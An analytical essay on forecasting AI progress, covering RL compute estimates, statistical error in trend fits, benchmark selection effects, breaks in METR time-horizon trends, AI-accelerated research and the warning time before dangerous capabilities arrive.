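Outsiders' estimates of RL compute can be badly wrong. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL took about 6×10^23 operations and cost $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that RL took 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, an experimental model, and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 per GPU-hour, the two runs cost $284,000. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts pretraining at 2.66 million GPU-hours, so RL used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, or 1.5% without R1-Zero.

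The estimate was therefore too high by a factor of at least 3.5 in dollars, and probably by more in operations. If RL runs at 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, as Denain and Wu assume, 142,000 hours would produce between 0.25×10^23 and 1×10^23 operations, at most a sixth of Erdil's figure.

Errors like this make returns look smaller than they are. Suppose that each generation really has ten times as much RL compute as the last, but that the estimate for each model has an independent error with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude. Every measured step contains two of these errors, one from each end. The slope estimate divides by the sum of squared steps, and the errors raise the average squared step from 1 to 1 + 2s². They don't change the average of the products in the numerator, so over many steps

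fitted slope ≈ true slope / (1 + 2s²)

If compute estimates are typically off by a factor of two (s = 0.3), a true slope of 0.75 log-odds per tenfold increase will appear to be about 0.64. If they are off by a factor of three (s = 0.5), it will appear to be about 0.50, and the forecast for a model that starts at 50% and gets 100 times more compute falls from 82% to 73%. With only two or three steps, chance could also make the measured slope too steep or too flat. The flattened slope would be suitable for predictions from equally poor compute estimates, but not for a developer planning a hundredfold increase, who knows the true size of the increase.

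Errors that change every model's estimate by the same factor don't affect the slope. For example, switching to Denain and Wu's lower range for chip utilisation would reduce every estimate by about half an order of magnitude but leave the ratio between any two models unchanged. In each simulation, they draw one utilisation rate and one chip price and apply them to all models, because they consider these to be mostly market-wide conditions. This seems reasonable for price but more doubtful for utilisation, because companies run RL with very different software and output lengths.

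Epoch's data had no estimates for reasoning models, so a commenter on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* asked o3 to guess the "effective training compute" of OpenAI's models. The commenter warned that the exercise doesn't really make sense.

### A worked forecast

An example shows how much a few more generations would help. Suppose a model passes 50% of a set of tasks and its developer plans to use 100 times more RL compute. One step is a tenfold increase in compute, so the lead time is two steps. The slope is 0.75 log-odds per step, close to the 0.69 and 0.76 from OpenAI's graphs. Everything else is an assumption: a volatility of 0.3 per step, independent and normally distributed shocks, and a record of two, four or eight past steps.

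A pass rate of 50% is 0 in log-odds. Two steps raise the log-odds to 1.5, so the median forecast is a pass rate of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%.

The variance comes from the random walk formula, with steps of compute in place of years. With four past steps, the variance is 0.3² × (2 + 2²/4) = 0.27, so the standard deviation is 0.52. For a volatility estimated from four steps, Student's multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.35. The interval is therefore 1.5 ± 1.22, or 0.28 to 2.72, which corresponds to pass rates of 57% to 94%.

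| Past steps | Standard deviation | Multiplier | Range in log-odds | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 6.31 | −2.29 to 5.29 | 9% to 99.5% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2.35 | 0.28 to 2.72 | 57% to 94% |
| 8 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 0.60 to 2.40 | 65% to 92% |

OpenAI's published record has only one step, which isn't enough for any interval, because a single change contains no information about volatility.

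The interval for two steps is too wide to be useful. Its lower end implies that 100 times more training would ruin the model, but the developer would presumably keep the old model if that happened. Most of the width comes from the multiplier of 6.31, which is large because the volatility is unknown. If the forecaster knew that the volatility was 0.3, the multiplier would be 1.64 and two past steps would give an interval of 63% to 92%. Even an infinitely long record would only narrow this to 69% to 90%.

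The forecast depends heavily on the assumed inputs. With four past steps, raising the volatility from 0.15 to 0.6 widens the interval from 71–89% to 28–98%. Replacing OpenAI's slope with Cognition's lowers the median from 82% to 62%.

### Would pooling help?

Hindcasts on past technologies give supporters of learning curves a good reply to complaints about sparse data. Each forecast used only five yearly changes, yet the stated probabilities matched the actual errors reasonably well when Lafond and colleagues pooled those errors across all 51 technologies.

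This shows that a short record needn't make a forecast miscalibrated. Pooling let Lafond and colleagues test the method, but it didn't narrow the individual forecasts, which still had the wide intervals that five changes imply.

The reply also applies only partly to RL. RL has one or two consecutive changes rather than five, and neither set of hindcasts tested windows that short. In simulations by Lafond and colleagues, the errors departed slightly from Student's distribution even with five changes, so they used simulated datasets to judge their short-window results. They also note that fitting more than one parameter to a short record often makes forecasts worse, which is a reason not to estimate a ceiling or a separate time trend for RL from a few released models. There is no pool of past RL forecasts to check, so a forecaster has to assume that errors for RL behave like those for polystyrene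 and transistors.

Partial pooling, which statisticians also call a hierarchical model, makes this assumption explicit and limits how much depends on it. The model treats RL as one member of a group whose volatilities differ but come from a common distribution. The estimate for RL is then a compromise between its own record and the group:

K² = (ν₀K₀² + (m − 1)K̂²) / (ν₀ + m − 1)

K₀ is the typical volatility in the group, K̂ is the volatility in RL's own m steps, and ν₀ measures how much weight to give the group, which is higher the more alike its members are. The multiplier comes from Student's distribution with ν₀ + m − 1 degrees of freedom, so using the group's data narrows the interval even when it leaves the volatility estimate unchanged.

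The volatilities that Lafond and colleagues report range from 0.016 for carbon black to 0.380 for memory chips. By a rough calculation, this spread gives a ν₀ of only about 2, so the evidence from all 51 technologies tells us about as much about volatility as two more steps of RL would. Even so, with two past steps and K₀ and K̂ both at 0.3, adding this evidence narrows the interval from 9–99.5% to 52–95%. A group of technologies with volatilities similar enough to give a ν₀ of 20 would narrow it only a little more, to 61–93%.

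RL might not be typical of the group. If a forecaster with two past steps adopts the group's volatility of 0.3 but RL's true volatility is 0.6, the 90% intervals will contain the outcome only 59% of the time. The forecaster would probably not notice this in advance, because a standard test on two steps has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a volatility twice as high as expected. The compromise formula offers some protection, but with so little RL data, its estimate will mostly follow the group.

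### Choosing the group

Technology volatilities are measured in log cost per year, so they can't be used directly to forecast log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. One solution is to calculate a technology's ratio of volatility to trend over a tenfold increase in experience and apply it to RL. Cumulative production of solar modules took about 7.2 years to grow tenfold. Over that time, log cost fell by 0.88 and yearly shocks of 0.145 added up to 0.145 × √7.2 = 0.39, so the ratio is 0.45. With RL's slope of 0.75, this implies a volatility of 0.33.

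The same calculation with other technologies gives very different forecasts for the model at 50%. The intervals treat the borrowed volatility as exact and assume two past steps of RL:

| Source of the volatility | Ratio to trend | Implied volatility for RL | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.23 | 0.17 | 72% to 89% |
| Hard disks | 0.34 | 0.25 | 66% to 91% |
| Solar modules | 0.45 | 0.33 | 60% to 93% |
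| Memory chips | 0.46 | 0.35 | 59% to 93% |
| Laser diodes | 0.61 | 0.46 | 50% to 95% |
| Primary magnesium | 1.11 | 0.84 | 22% to 99% |

The assumed volatility of 0.3 is near the middle of the electronics figures, which is mildly reassuring because electronics looks like the natural comparison, having improved fast for a long time. But the true volatility for RL could easily be higher than any of these figures. Most of the electronics records average over many producers, which smooths out fluctuations, while an RL score comes from one company's model.

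Borrowing the slope from other AI tasks is risky, even though they are a closer match in some ways because they share RL's scale and its kinds of surprises. *DeepSeek-R1* lists scores for R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a pretrained base. In log-odds, R1 scored higher by 1.81 on AIME, 1.23 on LiveCodeBench, 0.55 on GPQA Diamond and 0.29 on SWE-bench Verified. The paper attributes the small gain in software engineering to a shortage of suitable RL data. Gains from one training process therefore differed sixfold between benchmarks, so a slope from competition mathematics is a poor guide to, say, cyberattacks.

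These four benchmarks also don't provide four independent observations of volatility, because a better recipe or pretrained model tends to raise all the scores at once, just as it raises all the checkpoints in a run. A hierarchical model therefore needs a term for the shock shared by a whole generation, and estimating the size of that shock requires data from more generations.

The choice of group is a judgement, so a forecaster should make it before seeing the resulting interval and show the forecast for at least one other defensible group. If a decision depends on the worst case, the difference between 89% and 95% at the upper end of the interval matters, because the failure rate is 11% in one case and 5% in the other.

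### Missing and retired scores

Developers choose which scores to publish, which can bias both the slope and the volatility. Suppose a developer tests each new model on three equally relevant benchmarks, the measured gains have independent errors of 0.3 in log-odds, and the developer reports only the largest gain. On average, a true gain of 0.75 will appear as 1.0, so the forecast will be too high. Its interval will also be too narrow, because the reported gains will vary less than the gains on any one benchmark.

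Even on a single benchmark, a developer could truthfully report either good returns to RL or none, depending on the choice of score. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, more RL kept raising the share of puzzles that models solved on the first attempt. But for the larger models, the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly.

Test software adds further noise. Baronio and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex with three harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task), and its best score was 54.0%. OpenAI reported 56.8%, according to AIGazine. The gap is 0.11 in log-odds, over a third of the volatility assumed in the worked forecast. Anthropic had published no SWE-Bench Pro score for Claude Opus 4.6, so Baronio and colleagues ran the test themselves and reported the best of three harnesses. They used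 only one harness for their own models.

Benchmarks don't last long enough to supply a good series of data points. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. At the growth rates of 2024 and 2025, a company whose RL compute already matches its pretraining compute would increase its RL compute little more than tenfold in that time. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes developers moving from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks, to SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks in four languages. Scores on the two aren't interchangeable, so an analyst needs models with scores on both to connect the series, and connecting them adds error.

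Retiring benchmarks also creates a selection effect, because those on which models improved fastest disappear first. An analyst who relies only on benchmarks still in use will therefore tend to underestimate progress. Selective publication has the opposite effect, but there's no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### Building a hindcast for RL

Enough data is public for a modest hindcast. Epoch AI has a database of over 3,700 models, last updated on 24 November 2026, and a catalogue of specifications for more than 170 AI chips, which analysts can use to convert GPU-hours into operations. Someone would still have to collect figures for RL from technical reports and record each one as a range.

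Reporting only total compute may not be enough, because two runs with the same total can do very different amounts of training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) argues that RL papers should also report how they divided compute between generating attempts, updating the model and judging the results. Model size also matters, because a larger model uses more compute per token and so gets fewer attempts or updates from the same amount of compute.

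The analyst should fix the rules before fitting anything. Sensible rules would be to measure every model's first-attempt pass rate in log-odds, with the same harness and token limit, and to link models only if they share a pretrained base. For each forecast date, the analyst would hide everything published later, including corrections. A forecaster who had only the $1 million estimate for R1 would have used it, so the hindcast should too. The analyst would then forecast the next model's score from its actual increase in RL compute, much as Lafond and colleagues used actual production. These forecasts would need to beat two simple alternatives, a forecast of no change and a trend based on time alone.

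Checking whether forecast intervals are calibrated takes more forecasts than are currently available for RL. If 90% intervals are accurate, ten independent forecasts will still include two or more misses about 26% of the time. If the intervals actually contain only 70% of outcomes, ten forecasts will include no more than one miss about 15% of the time. Thirty forecasts make the test useful, because seven or more misses would occur about 3% of the time if the intervals were accurate and 84% of the time if they contained only 70% of outcomes.

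Academic experiments could supply 30 forecasts fairly soon, since Tan and colleagues alone trained 63 models. Those forecasts would test whether returns are predictable under a fixed recipe, but would provide little evidence about the shocks between commercial generations. The most convincing test for those shocks would be to publish forecasts of coming releases now and score them later, but this would be slow. If six companies each increased RL compute tenfold every 17 to 20 months, they would complete about four tenfold increases a year in total, and 30 of them would take seven or eight years. Forecasters could collect results faster by including smaller increases, which the Wright version of the formula can handle, but these are a weaker test of the slope.

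## Breaks in the trend

All the forecasts so far assume a constant slope. A break in trend is a lasting change in the rate of improvement, and it can make a forecast much less accurate than one unusual year does. Suppose the natural logarithm of some measure of AI performance has been rising by 1.2 a year. If an exceptional model lifts it by 0.5 and growth then continues at 1.2, an earlier forecast will be 0.5 too low next year and still 0.5 too low in five years. If the slope instead rises by 0.5, to 1.7 a year, the forecast will be 2.5 too low in five years. On the original scale, the five-year forecast will be too low by a factor of 12 after the change in slope, compared with 1.6 after the exceptional model.

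The random walk model treats a one-off jump as an ordinary shock, so its intervals allow for jumps, but it has no term for a change in slope. Sarma and colleagues point out that trend extrapolation in general assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

### Breaks in the older data

Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their cost records and did not model them. They argue that this does little harm because their hindcasts included the periods with breaks, so the measured errors already reflect them. To match those errors, they needed an autocorrelation of 0.63, which nearly doubles the variance of a long-range forecast. Breaks probably account for some of that increase.

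This defence works for AI if breaks in AI are about as common as in the older technologies, and about as large relative to yearly volatility. There is good reason to doubt the second condition. If the price of solar modules started falling 55% faster, the slope would change by 0.07 a year, which is less than half of a year's volatility. The same proportional change in a trend of 1.2 is 0.66 a year. If AI's yearly volatility is 0.4 (a guess, but high by the standards of electronics), that is more than one and a half times the volatility. Because AI improves so fast, a change of pace that looks ordinary in proportion quickly takes it outside intervals that were wide enough for solar panels.

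The defence also fails if the forecaster has a specific reason to expect a break soon, because average errors across 53 technologies can't reflect that knowledge.

### The AI record by date

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. It used four measures: its composite Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models get five attempts to submit working code. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added an observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

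Three of the four measures accelerated. They were best fit by separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, WeirdML V2. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under limits as tight as WeirdML's, but there was only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so the test could easily have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

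This is good evidence that progress accelerated, but weaker evidence about the shape of the acceleration, because several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The best-performing curve also benefited from hindsight, since it fits a separate line to reasoning models. The tests for those three measures began between January and September 2024, when hardly any reasoning models existed and nobody had much reason to treat them separately.

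METR's time horizons show a similar change. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR then enlarged its set of tasks, and on the current version, Time Horizon 1.1, horizons have grown roughly tenfold a year since 2024, which means doubling every three to four months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, give these values for individual models:

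| Model | Released | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 took six months, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half months. The doubling time would be five months at the low end of the interval and less than six weeks at the high end. Understanding AI concluded at the time that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little to measure it against. Since METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude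 Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although one kind of systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A systematic error would change the doubling time only if it grew with task length, which could happen if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

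A poor measure of ability can also create or hide a break. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If ability had grown steadily, horizons should have risen quickly through this range and then more slowly. Their growth sped up instead, so the uneven scale probably hides some of the acceleration in ability.

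The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff studied internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The earlier period already contains most of the speed-up from reasoning models, so this would be a further acceleration.

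The break could still be a jump rather than a change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted both a jump and a new slope to the same graph and found the new slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one. Over three years, the difference between slopes of 1.63 and 1.9 times the old one amounts to most of a year of progress at the old rate, and a forecaster has to estimate it from about a year of data.

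Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends exaggerate progress on real work. By Naam's figures, an extrapolation of METR's trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success in September 2026, while OpenAI's own data on its research work imply about 12 minutes. This gap is weak evidence of a break in the trend, because horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which is more relevant to whether the trend has broken. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but together with the WeirdML result, this slower growth suggests that the acceleration is strongest on tasks with checkable answers.

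### Exponential and saturating fits

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated February 2026, uses METR's data on 15 leading models to reach the opposite conclusion. It fits a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first, passes an inflection point and levels off. The fitted inflection is on 6 June 2025, so growth should already have been slowing when the paper came out. The curve's typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the logistic curve, because the paper scores both curves by their errors in minutes, which the logistic curve was fitted to minimise, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter, and both curves were scored on the data used to fit them. The paper acknowledges these problems.

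Released models have since exceeded the ceiling this curve implies. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. At this curve's inflection, in June 2025, the longest horizon was between o3's 1 hour 32 minutes and Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes, so the ceiling should be between 3 and 4 hours. Even if the fitted curve was as high as GPT-5 at that point, the ceiling would be only 4.6 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and the lower bound of its interval, 5.3 hours, is also above that ceiling. METR had published an estimate of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 in December, but the paper's data stop in November, and the estimate's lower bound of 1 hour 49 minutes was too low to rule out the implied ceiling.

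The paper's other model is harder to check. It multiplies a logistic curve for base capabilities by another for reasoning. Base capabilities pass their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. By July, METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models, so nobody can score the forecast on its own scale. Other evidence suggests that progress has not levelled off. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5 roughly on trend in June, although its 38 hard tasks could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 in September and reported a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The Anthropic index also shows acceleration up to October. There is no sign of a plateau yet, but one could still be starting, since only a few models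 have appeared since July.

There is a simple reason why early data cannot locate a ceiling. Write the logistic curve as

h(t) = H / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where H is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the date of the inflection. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly H·e^(r(t − t₀)). Doubling H and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves that expression unchanged. With a doubling time of seven months, a ceiling of 4 hours and a ceiling of 4,000 hours therefore fit the early record equally well, with inflections about six years apart. METR gives the same instability as a reason for not using logistic fits.

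Even among curves that keep rising, the choice of curve changes the forecast a lot. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the horizons and found that they matched the data equally well. The 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic.

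### What could cause the next break

A new training method is the kind of break with the clearest precedent, since reasoning models changed the slope in 2024. The February paper offers a theory of why this might keep happening. If capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own logistic curve, then each technology adds to the growth rate while it is young and stops adding to it once it matures. Growth therefore slows in steps unless new technologies arrive. On this theory, the shorter doubling times since 2024 require at least one new technology, and continued exponential growth requires more.

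Scaling up RL with the same method seems to have affected the trend less. Greenblatt thought it might bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps despite large increases in RL.

Developers could also run out of good training environments. The evidence for this is limited and comes mostly from individual cases, such as R1's small gain in software engineering and the run in which Cursor had to make harder tasks. The broad indices show no slowdown from such shortages. A slowdown would probably appear first in subjects where answers are hard to check.

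Slower growth in compute is the easiest break to predict, because scaling up RL gets expensive once it takes a large share of the budget. It breaks only trends plotted against date. If a tenfold increase in RL compute takes 18 months instead of 7, the yearly gain falls by more than half, but the curve against compute doesn't change. This is a strong argument for forecasting from compute, provided that the forecaster can predict how fast compute will grow.

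AI that speeds up AI research would bend both curves, and evidence of such a speedup has grown quickly. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR also thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

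A small experiment provides similar evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Randomised comparisons are rare in this field, but this one covers only one narrow task that is easy to score.

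Faster research on methods speeds up progress less than proportionally, because compute also contributes. Suppose progress becomes 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then make progress 1.72 times as fast. If methods account for half of progress, research on them would have to go 2.4 times as fast as before to produce that speedup. If methods account for only a third, it would have to go 3.2 times as fast.

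Feedback of this kind would cause a series of changes in the same direction. If the slope rises by 0.3 every year, a forecast with a constant slope will be 0.3 too low after one year, 0.9 after two and 1.8 after three, which is a factor of six. Older technologies are only a weak precedent. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long spans, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less. Engineers have long used computers to design better ones, but if that caused the acceleration, it acted slowly. Feedback in AI is also limited for now, since METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

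### Adding breaks to the error bars

A forecaster who can't predict the next break can still allow for it. Suppose that each year has probability p of a lasting change in slope, and that these changes average zero, have standard deviation s and are independent of one another. A change at the start of the forecast period acts for all τ years, so it moves the final value by τ times its own size. A change at the start of the last year moves it only once. Each year contributes a variance of p·s² multiplied by the square of the number of years remaining, which gives

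extra variance = p·s²·(1² + 2² + … + τ²)

For AI, p = 0.25 and s = 0.5 are reasonable guesses. METR's record covers less than eight years and contains one clear break and probably a second since late 2025. Two breaks in that time suggest p of about 0.25, but the true rate could easily be one every twenty years or four every five years. A change of 0.5 would raise a trend of 1.2 a year to 1.7, shortening the doubling time from seven months to about five.

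With these values and τ = 3, the sum of squares is 14 and the extra variance is 0.25 × 0.25 × 14 = 0.875. The error without breaks, for a yearly volatility of 0.4 and four past changes, has a variance of 0.16 × (3 + 9/4) = 0.84. Allowing for breaks therefore slightly more than doubles the variance. The effect depends strongly on lead time:

| Years ahead | Variance without breaks | Extra variance from breaks | 90% range without breaks | 90% range with breaks |
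|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.31 | factor of 3.1 | factor of 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 8.6 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 3.44 | factor of 9.1 | factor of 43 |

The factors apply both above and below the median and assume normally distributed errors with known volatility. Breaks hardly affect next year's forecast, but they account for two-thirds of the variance by the fifth year, because the sum of squares in the break term grows roughly with the cube of the lead time. The autocorrelation correction can't replace the break term in long-range forecasts, because it multiplies the variance by nearly the same factor at every long lead time.

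The normal distribution also describes these errors poorly. With p = 0.25, there is a 42% chance of no break in three years, so more outcomes will fall near the median than the table implies, and the tails will be longer. Feedback from AI research would also raise the average change above zero, which would shift the median as well as widen the range.

The same method applies to the worked RL forecast, in which a model at 50% gets 100 times more compute. If a tenfold step takes 18 months, a yearly p of 0.25 becomes about 0.35 per step. Setting s to 0.3 log-odds per step, or 40% of the slope, adds 0.35 × 0.09 × 5 = 0.16 to the variance of 0.27. With four past steps, the 90% interval widens from 57–94% to about 49–95%. The increase is fairly modest because the forecast covers only two steps and the interval was already wide.

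### Short windows, break models and averages

The simplest remedy is to estimate the trend from recent years only. A short window forgets old slopes quickly, but it also gives a noisier estimate. The formula for extra variance covers only future breaks, whereas a break inside the window makes the average past slope differ from the current one. With the same assumptions, the total variance of a three-year forecast is:

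| Past changes in the window | If there are never any breaks | With past and future breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 2.77 |

When breaks are this common, a three-year window is best, two or four years are almost as good, and eight is clearly worse. Longer windows kept reducing the errors in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, so breaks in their technologies must have been rarer or smaller than the table assumes. This is another reason not to rely on those hindcasts to cover breaks in AI. A short window also doesn't reduce the error from future breaks, which account for 0.875 of the variance in every row.

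An explicit break model estimates when the slope changed and uses only the new slope. Epoch's set of eight curves includes one that adds a break only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra parameters. Such a model usually detects a break late. With a yearly volatility of 0.4, the average slope over b years has a standard error of 0.4/√b, so a change of 0.5 is twice the standard error only after about two and a half years, even if the forecaster knows the old slope exactly. By then, with p = 0.25, there is about an even chance of another break. More frequent measurements hardly shorten the delay, because the accuracy of a random walk's estimated trend depends on the length of the record, not the number of points in it.

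Forecasters can identify a break sooner if they know its cause. Someone who suspected in late 2024 that reasoning models were a different kind of technology could have fitted a separate trend line to them after a few releases. Break models are therefore most useful for changes with a visible cause, such as a new training method or the end of cheap increases in RL compute. A model that searches for breaks automatically will also find some that are only noise.

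Averaging several models avoids having to decide whether a break has happened. The variance of the combined forecast is the average variance of the models plus the variance between their medians. For example, a straight line with the historical doubling time of 210 days predicts a 37-fold increase over three years, and one with the 2025 doubling time of 135 days predicts a 280-fold increase. If each has a variance of 0.84 and gets half the weight, the variance between their medians adds 1.0, for a total of 1.85. The break formula gives a similar variance of 1.72, although it starts from quite different assumptions.

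Epoch's results favour averaging the curves, since none won clearly enough to justify dropping all the others. Its test for near-ties is a sensible way to choose which curves to include. The test keeps any curve that beats the overall winner in at least 5% of trials, each of which leaves out a little of the data. The weights are still a matter of judgement, and the average covers only the possibilities represented by the included curves. If they all have a constant slope, the average will miss a steady acceleration.

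Cotra's forecast from January 2026 is an informal example. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend was the right one, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra described the software forecasts as "much too conservative". Cotra had allowed for a faster trend but had probably given it too little weight.

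For forecasts of two or three years, a three-year window with a term for future breaks seems the best default. It needs only two extra numbers, and a forecaster can show how the interval changes with each. Averaging in one model with steady acceleration would cover feedback from AI research, which a symmetrical term for breaks handles badly.

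## Warning time before dangerous capabilities

Capability forecasts are useful for safety mainly because preparation takes time. Warning time is the interval between the first credible forecast or sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival. Developers can use this time to build safeguards, and governments can use it to get vulnerable software fixed. To estimate warning time, a forecaster has to convert the range of capabilities predicted for a given date into a range of dates when the dangerous capability could arrive.

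### From capability to dates

Suppose the natural logarithm of some measure of capability rises by 1.0 a year, with a yearly volatility of 0.4 estimated from four past changes. The dangerous level is 2.0 units above today's best model. If the measure is the task time horizon, the dangerous horizon is 7.4 times as long as today's. At the average pace, models will reach the dangerous level in two years.

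For a date τ years ahead, the forecaster compares the expected gap with the size of the likely error:

z = (1.0·τ − 2.0) / (0.4·√(τ + τ²/4))

The chance of having passed the threshold is the share of Student's t-distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, that lies below z. After one year, expected progress is 1.0 unit short of the threshold and the standard deviation is 0.45, so z is −2.24 and the chance is about 6%. If the volatility were known, the normal distribution would apply and the chance would be 1.3%.

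| Years ahead | Expected progress | Standard deviation | Chance of being past the threshold | Chance of having crossed at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 6% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 86% |

The differences between rows give the distribution over dates. There is a 6% chance that capability passes the threshold in the first year, 44% in the second, 32% in the third, and 18% later or never. The distribution is skewed toward later dates. The 10th percentile is about 14 months, 10 months before the median, and the 90th percentile is about 45 months, 21 months after it.

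The figures in the last column are slightly higher because a random walk can cross the threshold and then fall back. The danger begins at the first crossing, since someone could misuse or steal that model even if the next one is weaker. These figures assume that capability changes continuously, but new models arrive in steps, so the true difference is probably smaller.

### Why the median date is too late

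A developer that plans to have its safeguards ready at the median date has an even chance of being late. If the safeguards take nine months to build, it would start work in 15 months, and by then there is a 12% chance that a model has passed the threshold. To keep the chance of being late to 10%, the developer has to finish within 14 months and therefore start within five. Keeping the chance to 5% means starting within three months.

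The acceptable risk of being late depends on how the harm from being late compares with the harm from being ready too early. If each month of being late does ten times as much harm as each month of being early, total expected harm is lowest when the chance of being late is 1 in 11, which again means finishing in about 14 months. The ratio of ten is invented, and it may be far too low for a capability that could cause a catastrophe.

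Allowing for breaks in the trend raises the one-year figure only from 6% to about 7%, but matters more for distant thresholds.

### When a developer speeds up

The forecasts so far assume that compute keeps growing as before. If a developer doubles the growth rate of the logarithm of its compute, progress under Wright's law doubles to 2.0 units a year and the median time to reach the threshold falls from two years to one, while under Moore's law the median stays at two years. The chance of being past the threshold after one year is 50% under Wright's law and 6% under Moore's.

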